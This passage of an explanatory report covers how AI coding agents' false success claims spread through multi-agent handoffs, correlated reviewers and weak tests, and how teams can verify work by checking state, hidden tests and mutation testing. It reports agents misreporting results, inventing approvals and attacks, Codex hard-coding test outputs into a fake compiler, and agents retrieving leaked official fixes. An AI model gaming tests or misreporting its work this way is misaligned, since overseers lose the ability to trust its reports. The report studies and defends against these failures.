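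The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation said a rollback covers database changes. These accounts don't show whether the agent had tried a rollback, misunderstood its tools or made up an answer. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that was still recoverable. Replit's chief executive said the company had since separated development databases from production ones and improved its rollback system. The separation protects the data even if the agent's next report is wrong.

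### Accepting work by its state

In all these cases, someone discovered the truth by looking at something that the agent's report could not change. A team can make that a routine step before it accepts an agent's work:

1. Before the run, write down what the state must be afterwards. For the refund endpoint, the payment provider's records must show one refund of the right amount for a test order, and no change to any other payment.
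2. Keep the check where the agent can't read or edit it. The agent still needs a complete description of the task, but it shouldn't know exactly which order or record the check will examine.
3. After the agent stops, have a separate program read the state directly, using its own login. It should also confirm which version of the software is running.
4. Save the agent's report, but let the state decide. If the two disagree, treat the task as failed and the report as a second fault to investigate.

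In the browser experiment, the developer found all 91 false reports with this method. The experiment also showed why the check has to stay hidden from the agent. In one set of runs, the harness accidentally included a description of a planted fault in the agent's instructions. The false reports disappeared, and for a few hours the developer thought three ways of preventing them had worked.

The check can also be wrong. The same developer had written a script to confirm a pattern in the failed runs, but it looked for the pattern only in those runs and could only have returned 100%. Developers should therefore test a new check on at least one known failure and one known success. Ordinary test suites have this problem too, and it gets worse when an agent writes its own tests.

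A check with an incomplete success condition will also pass faulty work, such as the insecure variant of the refund endpoint described earlier. Yang and colleagues found that 71 of their 339 disputed claims described behaviour that failed under some condition. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page always requested 100 results, so the user saw no change, but a check of the new default would have passed.

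Some claims cannot be checked against the system's final state. An agent may leave the repository in the same condition whether it diagnosed a fault correctly or guessed. Luu wanted to know which commit had caused a bug, and the only reliable check was to try both versions in the real environment. Explanations of this kind made up 12% of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues studied.

A payment provider may take days to complete a refund, so an immediate check could reject a refund that the agent issued correctly or accept one that later fails. For an action that can't be reversed, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a check after the run comes too late to prevent the loss.

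Reddy and colleagues tested a check for such cases that runs earlier, before the airline agent changes a booking. A short program compared the proposed change with the database and the airline's rules, then either allowed it or rejected it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent could try something else. With four of these checks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain.

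Nearly all the improvement came from one gate, which blocked forbidden cancellations and was right all 161 times it acted. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so each rule needs its own test. The gates also raised the success rate of the newer gpt-5.2 from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the margin of error for the gain runs from almost zero to 21 points. A gate can only enforce a rule that someone has coded, and an agent it stops may still fail the task. In a retail simulation whose tools already refused forbidden changes, the gates added little.

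## How one agent's false claim becomes another agent's premise

A person who doubts an agent's report can open the program and try it. In a system of several agents, the reader is often another agent, which starts its own work from the report. The lead agent in the refund example did this when it repeated the subagent's word "verified" without opening the code. If a third agent had then written a help page for the support staff, the page would have described a button that returns money and looked like further evidence that the button works.

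### What a handoff leaves out

A handoff between two agents usually takes four steps:

1. The first agent does its task, and the harness stores every command and result in that agent's history.
2. The first agent writes a short summary.
3. The harness gives the second agent the summary without the history, which is often too long to pass on.
4. The second agent plans its work from the summary. Unless it inspects the files or the database, it has no other account of their state.

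In the refund example, the subagent's history showed that the trial's output had passed through a second program and that the test used a stand-in for the payment provider. Either detail would have given the lead agent a reason to check, but the summary left out both. A summary can omit a security requirement in the same way. Repeated handoffs add to the loss. If each handoff keeps 90% of the key points and the losses are independent, about 59% remain after five handoffs (0.9⁵). The 90% rate is within the range of Liu's relay tests.

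A summary can also add things that never happened. When an agent's history grows too long, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the history, the harness deletes most of the original, and the model continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested whether such summaries contain unfounded permissions or restrictions. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on simulated office and coding tasks, while a separate ledger recorded what each task allowed. After compaction, the model continuing the task received only the system prompt and the summary, without the user's original request.

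On tasks held back for testing, 1.2% of Qwen's summaries contained an unfounded restriction and 0.1% contained a false approval. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. These rates are probably too low, because the AI readers that confirmed the cases were given only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still described the change as conditionally approved.

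Chu then reran the successors with the false approvals replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu decided to pool the first 120 runs only after seeing the results, so this evidence is suggestive. The planned test found no significant effect for restrictions. The clearest result came from changing the prompt. Replacing the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one about where such requirements come from cut unfounded restrictions from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%.

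An agent may also receive the evidence it needs and fail to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs, most of them from the Who&When collection. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

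Typically, one agent passed a false belief to a second agent, which acted on it. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never saw the user's real question. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response to these warnings fully removed the error. The lead agent usually changed its next action but kept the belief behind the problem. Wang and colleagues have not measured how well the annotating model agrees with people, so these counts are provisional.

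A text search exposed a fault in the harness. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one hand-built team of agents, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent with an error. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's labels blame an agent other than the lead agent for 21 of these 25 failures, so researchers who test blame-assignment methods against the labels are partly rewarding wrong answers.

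### A verdict read too late

Even an accurate message can't prevent a mistake if the agent acts before reading it. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the developer therealjhuber describes a hobby project in which Claude Code wrote changes and OpenAI's Codex reviewed them. On 30 May 2026, Claude issued two commands in one batch, one to read Codex's verdict on a pull request and one to merge the pull request. The verdict was "BLOCKED", but the merge had gone through by the time Claude saw it. Codex had found a real fault, which a later change fixed.

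A model writes all the commands in a batch before it sees any of their results. Putting the check before the merge therefore doesn't help unless the harness makes the merge depend on the check's result. The developer recommends reading the verdict in one step and acting on it in the next. A stricter option is to have the code-hosting service refuse any merge until it has an approval for that exact commit.

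Over the next half hour, Claude wrote a note about a nonexistent attack on the project, retracted it, then reported the attack again and asked the developer how to proceed. The developer asked for a handoff document with no invented details, but Claude wrote in the document that a command had returned a run of consecutive numbers, when the command had returned an empty list. Claude caught the mistake on rereading, but a new session that received the document would have had no reason to doubt the numbers. This is one person's account, and its quotations come from a transcript that the same agent searched.

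### Building on code that nobody checked

Agents can pass on a false premise without writing a summary, because an agent that finds code in a repository usually treats it as finished work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the effect with 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier requests, and worked on the code that the previous one had left. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

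The ten models completed about 95% of requests on average when each request started from sound code. In the chains, only 51% of attempts ended with every test passing, and in 39% the agent also got every step right first time and never broke earlier work. Independent errors could account for the 39%, since 0.95²⁰ is about 36%. The effect of a false premise appears after the first mistake, when the next request failed about twice as often as it did on a clean base. The requests that followed a mistake were harder, which explains part of the difference, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code.

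The models did almost as well on agents' code that had passed the hidden tests as on human code, so undetected mistakes, not agent authorship, caused the damage. Telling agents only that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but agents also broke something that had worked more often. They repaired more of their mistakes when the message named the failing test. Cuadron and Gupta advise sending such messages directly to the subagent that did the work, as well as to the agent that delegated it.

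### Which agents an agent believes

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it knew only through reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the lying rate rose, accuracy in the routing task fell to 0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

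In another experiment, agents needed to trust a colleague who disagreed with the group. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four members knew favoured the worse option, but each member also knew a fact the others didn't, which should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups went wrong by failing to share or use what their members knew.

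Telling agents to be more sceptical in general would help against the lying scout, but it could also make a group less willing to believe the one member who has the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this by making trust depend on the source, for example through reputation or rules of evidence in court. Agents seldom have a lasting reputation, and the name on their work may be false. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with conflicting goals sometimes disguised their services or code as another agent's.

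In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and programming, and analysed the 3,211 runs that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They used language models to sort the errors into six categories, and a run could have errors in several.

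| Category | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recover from an error or use a correction | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Agreeing or deciding badly | 2,677 | 83.4% |
| Poor coordination, for example by a moderator | 1,702 | 53.0% |
| Misusing tools or evidence | 1,430 | 44.5% |
| Misunderstanding the task or reasoning badly | 1,390 | 43.3% |
| Failing to exchange or challenge arguments | 456 | 14.2% |

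Agents misread evidence in only 14 runs, but in 300 (9.3%) they ignored a relevant result or didn't share it. In 29 runs, an agent had relevant information but didn't communicate it clearly. Agents ignored a useful correction, such as a test result, in 494 runs (15.4%).

These shares are smaller than the 72% of failed runs in which Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence, but that study counted any such evidence in the trace. A closer comparison is the 1,993 debates (62.1%) in which agents kept a mistaken interpretation after a correction or a rival interpretation had appeared. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in these debates, at 35%, but failures to recover appeared in 37% of them and 94% of comparable failed debates. The annotation instructions differed between the two groups, so only a large gap like this one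 is informative.

An agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether to believe it. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points to 89 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to 93 in those that ended with a correct one. Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate, and the share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. The tasks included programming problems but no agents working together in a repository, so the rates may differ in software projects.

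### Why agreement among similar models is weak evidence

A team may have several agents review the same work to catch false claims. In an invented example, three agents review the refund code and each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, or 8 faults in 1,000. If they share a blind spot, they all miss the same 200 faults in 1,000, and the second and third reviews catch nothing new.

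Partial overlap in the faults that reviewers miss is nearly as bad. Suppose 10% of the faults are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but all three together miss 10.1%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring that below 10%.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which agents come to share errors. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, which can happen even if they never communicate. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Having reviewers work separately reduces conformity bias but does not prevent monoculture collapse.

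Agents that run on the same model differ only in their harness and context, so when these also match, the agents tend to make the same choices. In an early version of one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a git branch (a separate line of development) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A shared mistake is harder to notice than a shared branch name because it looks like agreement.

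Models from different companies also make similar errors, perhaps because they learn from overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Errors were more alike among more accurate models, so replacing weak reviewers with strong ones doesn't necessarily make their votes more independent.

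The value of a panel can be expressed as an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine LLM judges was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. However, different models made less similar errors than two copies of one model trained with different seeds, so a mixed panel is still better.

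Voting can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

None of these three tests measured code review, but Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that coding errors are correlated too. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the models' results had been independent, fewer than one of the 280 chains would have fallen into either group. Some of this correlation arises because hard tasks are hard for every model, but a reviewer is still most likely to fail on the work where the author also failed. The assumed miss rate of 20% is also optimistic, since seven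 of the ten models accepted 77 to 95% of the faulty implementations they were asked to review.

source·shift's developer account *We Ran a 3-Source Bug Hunt* describes a team that used Claude Opus, five Claude Sonnet agents and Codex to search a program for bugs, and four more Sonnet agents to check the findings. The checkers agreed on every disputed bug and downgraded the most serious ones. The team noticed only then that all the checkers belonged to the same model family as most of the searchers.

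One downgrade was easy to confirm. A searcher had found a function that creates an outdated background process and reported that the process was running, but code further down the file started it only when a particular setting was on. Four other downgrades rested on judgements about how serious a bug was, and the unanimous vote added little support for them. They may still have been right, and the team sent the disputed cases to people for review.

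### Checking the file instead of the argument

When two models disagree, a person has a reason to check, though the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. In *Three Agents Got Into an Argument // The Repo Won*, the developer atomicspacekitten describes asking Claude about a repository. Claude said the repository's README, the file that introduces a project, still presented an old way of working as current. GPT fetched the same repository and reported that the README correctly marked the old method as outdated. Over four turns, both models' replies became more certain. Claude cited section headings as proof, while GPT attributed Claude's mistake first to reading the wrong file and then to reading an outdated copy of the page.

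The developer then asked Claude Code, which had access to the files, to check. It ran git's "show" command, which prints a file as the repository stores it, and searched the output. GPT had been right about the README, and some of the headings Claude had cited did not exist. Nobody established whether Claude had read an outdated page or made up the headings. GPT's first explanation was wrong, and the developer regarded its second as a guess.

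This is a single anecdote, but the agent that settled the dispute came from the same family as the one that was wrong. It succeeded because it read the file, which a panel of independent models arguing from memory could not have done. Reading the file would not have helped with a question it couldn't answer, such as why Claude had made the mistake.

The same principle can improve handoffs. After the premature merge, therealjhuber recommended that every claim in a handoff document state how the agent verified it and include a command to repeat the check. For the refund endpoint, the subagent would have had to write that its test used a stand-in for the payment provider and that it had not checked the provider's records for the refund. The lead agent would then have known what remained unchecked.

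Ordinary software can also check some claims as they pass between agents. *Maat* (2026) describes a system that checks the values in each handoff against fixed rules, so that a discount invented by one agent doesn't end up on an invoice from the next. The system can reject only errors that break one of those rules. An agent that receives a reference to evidence also can't rely on it without looking it up, because the reference may be invented, as the phantom commit's identifier was.

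## Tests and reviews that pass broken code

A lead agent can check a subagent's summary by running the test suite itself. In the refund example, every test would have passed, because the tests used a stand-in for the payment provider. An agent can therefore run the tests, report the result accurately and still hand over code that doesn't work.

### How a passing test misses a fault

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The line that compares them is called an assertion. Broken code can pass a test in several ways.

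| Why the test passes | How it could happen in the refund endpoint | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code and test share a wrong assumption | The provider expects amounts in pence, but both the code and the test use pounds | An expected value taken from the provider's documentation |
| A stand-in replaces the part that fails | The stand-in accepts the shop's order number, which the real provider doesn't recognise | A trial refund on the provider's own test service |
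| Someone weakened the assertion | The test required a refund of £50. When it failed, the agent changed it to require only a reply. | A separate review of every change to existing tests |
| The code memorised the answers | The code returns "refunded" for the order numbers that appear in the tests | Different order numbers |
| The code swallows the error | The provider refuses the refund, but the code records the refusal in a log and returns "success" | A test in which the provider refuses |

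Code and its tests are especially at risk of sharing a wrong assumption when one agent writes both, because the agent can carry the same misunderstanding of the task into each.

Programmers often call a stand-in a mock. Mocks keep tests fast and repeatable, and a test that uses one doesn't move real money. But a mock behaves as its author believed the other system would, and that belief may be wrong or out of date.

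Hora and Robbes found that 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits that touched tests. Their program looked for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so agents could appear to use more mocks just because they label them more consistently than people do. Agent commits that weren't marked as such also make the comparison less reliable, because they were counted with the others. The study is evidence that agents add mocks more often, but it didn't examine whether any mock concealed a fault, so it doesn't show that agents' tests miss more bugs.

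### Programs that pass only the visible tests

An agent that can see the tests may write a program that passes them but does little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercised one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues kept back a second set that combined the features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests joined two tables or grouped rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query. They measured the difference

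Δ = *s*ᵥ − *s*ₕ

where *s*ᵥ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*ₕ the share of held-out tests. A program that meets the whole specification passes both sets, so its Δ is 0.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests differed widely. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and held-out scores averaged 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods used to direct its attempts. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was a weak predictor of any one result (*R*² = 0.21).

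The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The harness directing the search kept the lookup table instead because it ranked programs by their visible score. A harness that ranks programs this way can discard a better one that the agent has already written.

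Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because each command had its own code and didn't share information about columns with the others. That task has 11 held-out tests, so a single test changes the score by about nine percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. But they acknowledge that the database program wasn't a deliberate attempt to do this. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the visible tests overstated a program's quality, but weak evidence that the agent tried to cheat.

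Showing the agent more demanding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9. In the compiler task, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

A large test suite and human supervision can still miss a whole class of errors. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed an established suite of more than 900 programs, and in SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that called a two-argument function with three arguments. The established suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The 83.3% may also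 be too high, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite that had guided the compiler's development.

### Patches that stop the crash and leave the bug

Developers can test a security repair by running the program on an input that used to crash it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this test with a stricter one on 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they collected the tests the project's maintainers had added alongside the real fix. They then ran three Claude models in the same harness.

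| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 wrote patches that stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. The older tests were almost no help in detecting faulty patches, since about 95% of each model's patches passed them.

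A bug in the programming language PHP shows how broken code can pass tests. PHP's "range" function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when given the number 9.9 and an empty list. A defensive patch can stop the crash by raising an error unless both endpoints are text. That patch passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects the number 9.9 with the text "0", which PHP should accept by converting the text to a number. The maintainers' new test tries that combination.

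On the 25 bugs in C and C++ projects, giving Sonnet 4.0 instructions for building and testing the program raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests, a stricter measure, rose from 28% to 36%, which is only two more bugs.

Newer models can stop nearly all the original crashes, but many of their patches still fail stricter checks. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 C and C++ vulnerabilities. A patch had to withstand variants of the crashing input, behave like a hand-checked reference fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.2% of the original crashes but met all these conditions in only 59.2% of tasks. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the latter figure to 61.5%.

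This figure is close to Opus 4.7's 60.7% only by coincidence. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so the bugs were unusually hard to diagnose.

In 81 tasks, Codex stopped the original crash but failed another check. Of those patches, 41 added a narrow safeguard near the crash. Shen and colleagues describe a patch of this kind for mruby, a version of the programming language Ruby. Because of a wrong number in its compiler, mruby failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, and a later part of the program that expected an array crashed. The agent added a check at the point of the crash but did not fix the compiler. Similar operations could still crash, and if the first argument was an array, the program carried on with the wrong data without reporting an error.

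Comparing outputs helps catch such patches. When Shen and colleagues dropped that comparison and kept their other checks, the average success rate rose by 8.1 points. They examined the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and found all of them wrong.

### Where insecure code enters the pipeline

Ordinary tests often miss security flaws because they check that a program works for a normal user, not what an attacker could make it do. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* traced such flaws through seven agent frameworks. MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder divide the work among several agents, while Mini SWE-Agent, Aider and OpenHands use one. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

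The researchers gave each framework 150 tasks in the programming language Python. Of these, 85 came from SecurityEval, which supplies insecure code to rewrite, and 65 came from CVEfixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities. Each patch went through four automatic checks:

1. The code must parse.
2. Its imports must resolve, its structure must be sound, and it must pass any tests supplied with the task.
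3. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known security problems, must find nothing of high severity.
4. A risk score must stay below 15. The score rises when input from a user could reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, and falls when the code contains safeguards.

A patch that passed the first two checks but failed either of the others became a candidate. A researcher read all 252 candidates from the 1,030 usable traces and confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 39 of these, the agent had attempted a relevant defence but hadn't completed it. A second researcher independently coded 35 candidates, with substantial agreement (κ = 0.71). The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but this isn't a general failure rate, because the team chose many of the tasks to find particular patterns.

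The team classified every case by failure type, the agent role that first showed the failure, the stage where it entered and its location in the code. Different types of failure often appeared in different places.

| Type of failure | Cases | Example | Most common location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the agent leaves out a necessary defence | 82 (48.2%) | It renames variables and adds a length check but keeps the unsafe system command | Calls to existing functions (35 cases) |
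| Introduction: the agent adds a new weakness | 52 (30.6%) | It writes a secret key directly into the code | Configuration (32 cases) |
| Inadequacy: the agent adds a defence that doesn't hold | 36 (21.2%) | It permits only listed commands but still runs them in a way that lets an attacker add others | Handling of user input (33 cases) |

The researchers rated 22 cases as critical, and 17 of those were omissions. Inadequate defences had the highest average risk score. These defences may also mislead a reviewer who sees a safeguard and assumes somebody has dealt with the problem.

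In the frameworks with several agents, most failures began before any agent wrote code. The researchers attributed each failure to the first role whose output showed the weakness, then traced that weakness to the final patch.

| Path through the pipeline | Cases |
|---|---|
| The planner leaves out a security requirement, the engineer follows the plan and the reviewer misses it | 31 |
| The architect's design leaves out or weakens a defence, and the reviewer misses it | 29 |
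| The architect's design adds a new weakness, and the reviewer misses it | 27 |
| The engineer's code goes out without a review | 20 |
| The engineer adds a weakness while writing the code | 6 |
| Other paths that involve a quality-assurance role | 2 |

In one task, the agents had to stop users from reading files outside a permitted folder. The planner listed steps to read the file and format the reply but didn't mention the restriction. The engineer joined the user's text to the folder's name, so a user could still enter a path that led outside it. The reviewer checked that the function worked and approved it. Neither later agent restored the restriction that the planner had left out. The same happens to requirements left out of the summaries that agents pass to one another.

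These cases can't show how often reviewing agents miss a flaw, because the collection of failures leaves out patches whose flaws a reviewer caught and the engineer fixed. Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence, finding that most models accepted most of the faulty code they reviewed.

The frameworks with several agents also failed more often, with 115 failures in about 600 runs (19%) compared with 55 in about 450 (12%) for single agents. Most of the difference came from new weaknesses, which appeared in about 7% of multi-agent runs and about 2% of single-agent runs. All 27 cases in which the architect's design added a new weakness came from ChatDev and MetaGPT. Both write extra files, such as configuration templates, that the tests and the reviewers might both miss, and some of the new weaknesses appeared in those files.

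On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, accounting for 107 of the 170 failures. Changing how the agents were organised therefore left many shared mistakes in place. Every framework used the same model and similar prompts, so the study can't show which of these caused the overlap.

### What reviewers reject, and what they miss

A project's maintainers apply standards that its tests don't cover. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' reviews with test results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench problems. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7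 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, without being told which patches were written by humans. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing pull requests, even after allowing for how inconsistently humans judge patches.

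Some of the rejected submissions failed to solve the problem or damaged other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half were broken. The maintainers also had to work without their usual automatic checks, and the agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would. METR expects that better prompts could solve many of these problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

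Estimates of how much work an agent can do also depend on how success is judged. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the code. METR considers these estimates less stable because the benchmark's tasks cover a fairly narrow range of lengths, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

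Asking an agent to criticise its own work is easier than asking a maintainer, but it gave poor and erratic results in earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues, so there is little reason to rely on it. Agents tried to improve code according to a visible score, and the harness sometimes asked the model whether it was exploiting that score. In 43 tasks on code for graphics processors, the share of attempts that improved only the visible score was 78.5% without self-review, 61.5% with a review after 15% of steps, and about 80% with reviews after 10% or 20% of steps. In ten other programming problems, a review after each apparent improvement raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

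### Tests that reject correct code

Evaluation software can also record a correct fix as a failure. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a vulnerability in Fiber, a toolkit for building web services, and rewrote an existing test to cover the fix. The maintainers' new test changed the same lines of the same file. When the evaluation software tried to add it, the two edits clashed and the software recorded a failed patch. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues avoid them by restoring the original test files before adding the maintainers' version.

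The harness can also cause a failure that looks like the model's fault. Claude Code sent every system command to a second model for a safety check, but Le and colleagues had not configured access to that model. Each command therefore took about 120 seconds to start. The delay affected large projects most, because agents needed more commands to explore and test them, and some agents ran out of time.

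The tests for SWE-bench Verified also have known weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR asked SWE-bench Verified maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true share could be close to a fifth.

Before telling an agent to fix a failed test, a developer should find out whether the fault is in the code, the test or the harness. If the test is wrong, the agent can make it pass only by changing the test or breaking correct code.

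### Keeping some tests from the agent

A team can use held-out tests in its own work, as researchers do. Suppose the refund endpoint has visible tests for a full refund, a partial refund and an order with a discount. The code passes all three, but it calculates partial refunds from the price before the discount. A held-out test combines partial refunds with a discount. In this test, a customer pays £40 for a £50 order, returns half of it and later returns the rest. The two refunds should total £40, but the code pays £25 each time, which is £10 too much in total.

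Such tests take work to write, because someone has to derive the right answers from the specification and not from the agent's code. SpecBench averages 93 held-out tests and 59 visible ones per task, and each task also needed a reference program that passed both sets. Shen and colleagues checked every reference fix by hand and spent 20 minutes of computer time per task generating new inputs. A team repairing a newly discovered bug has no reference fix. It can compare the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs, but this will not reveal faults that both versions share.

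Tests and answers used to judge an agent's work must also stay hidden from the agent. Le and colleagues observed one agent download the official fix from the web within its first four tool calls and another find a nearly identical fix in the project's git history. A third read the official fix from a folder that the harness had left accessible. Even without such a leak, an agent that repeatedly learns whether its work passes the hidden tests can adjust the code until it does. A team should save some tests for the final decision and replace them once their results have guided the agent's work.

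### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would detect a fault. A tool makes a small change to the code, runs the tests and records whether any of them fail. It then restores the code and tries another change.

Suppose the refund code sends money only if the refund is less than or equal to the amount paid, and marks the order as refunded only if the provider returns status 200. It has two tests, both using a stand-in provider that always returns 200. Test A requests £10 from a £50 payment and expects a refund. Test B requests £60 from the same payment and expects a refusal.

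| Planted change | Test A | Test B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only refunds greater than the payment | Fails | Fails | Caught |
| Remove the limit | Passes | Fails | Caught |
| Require the refund to be less than the payment | Passes | Passes | Missed |
| Ignore the provider's status | Passes | Passes | Missed |

The mutation score is the number of faults caught divided by the number planted, leaving out changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. Here it is 2/4, or 50%, although both tests pass on the original code. The missed changes show which tests to add. A test that requests the full £50 would catch the third change, and one using a stand-in that refuses the refund would catch the fourth.

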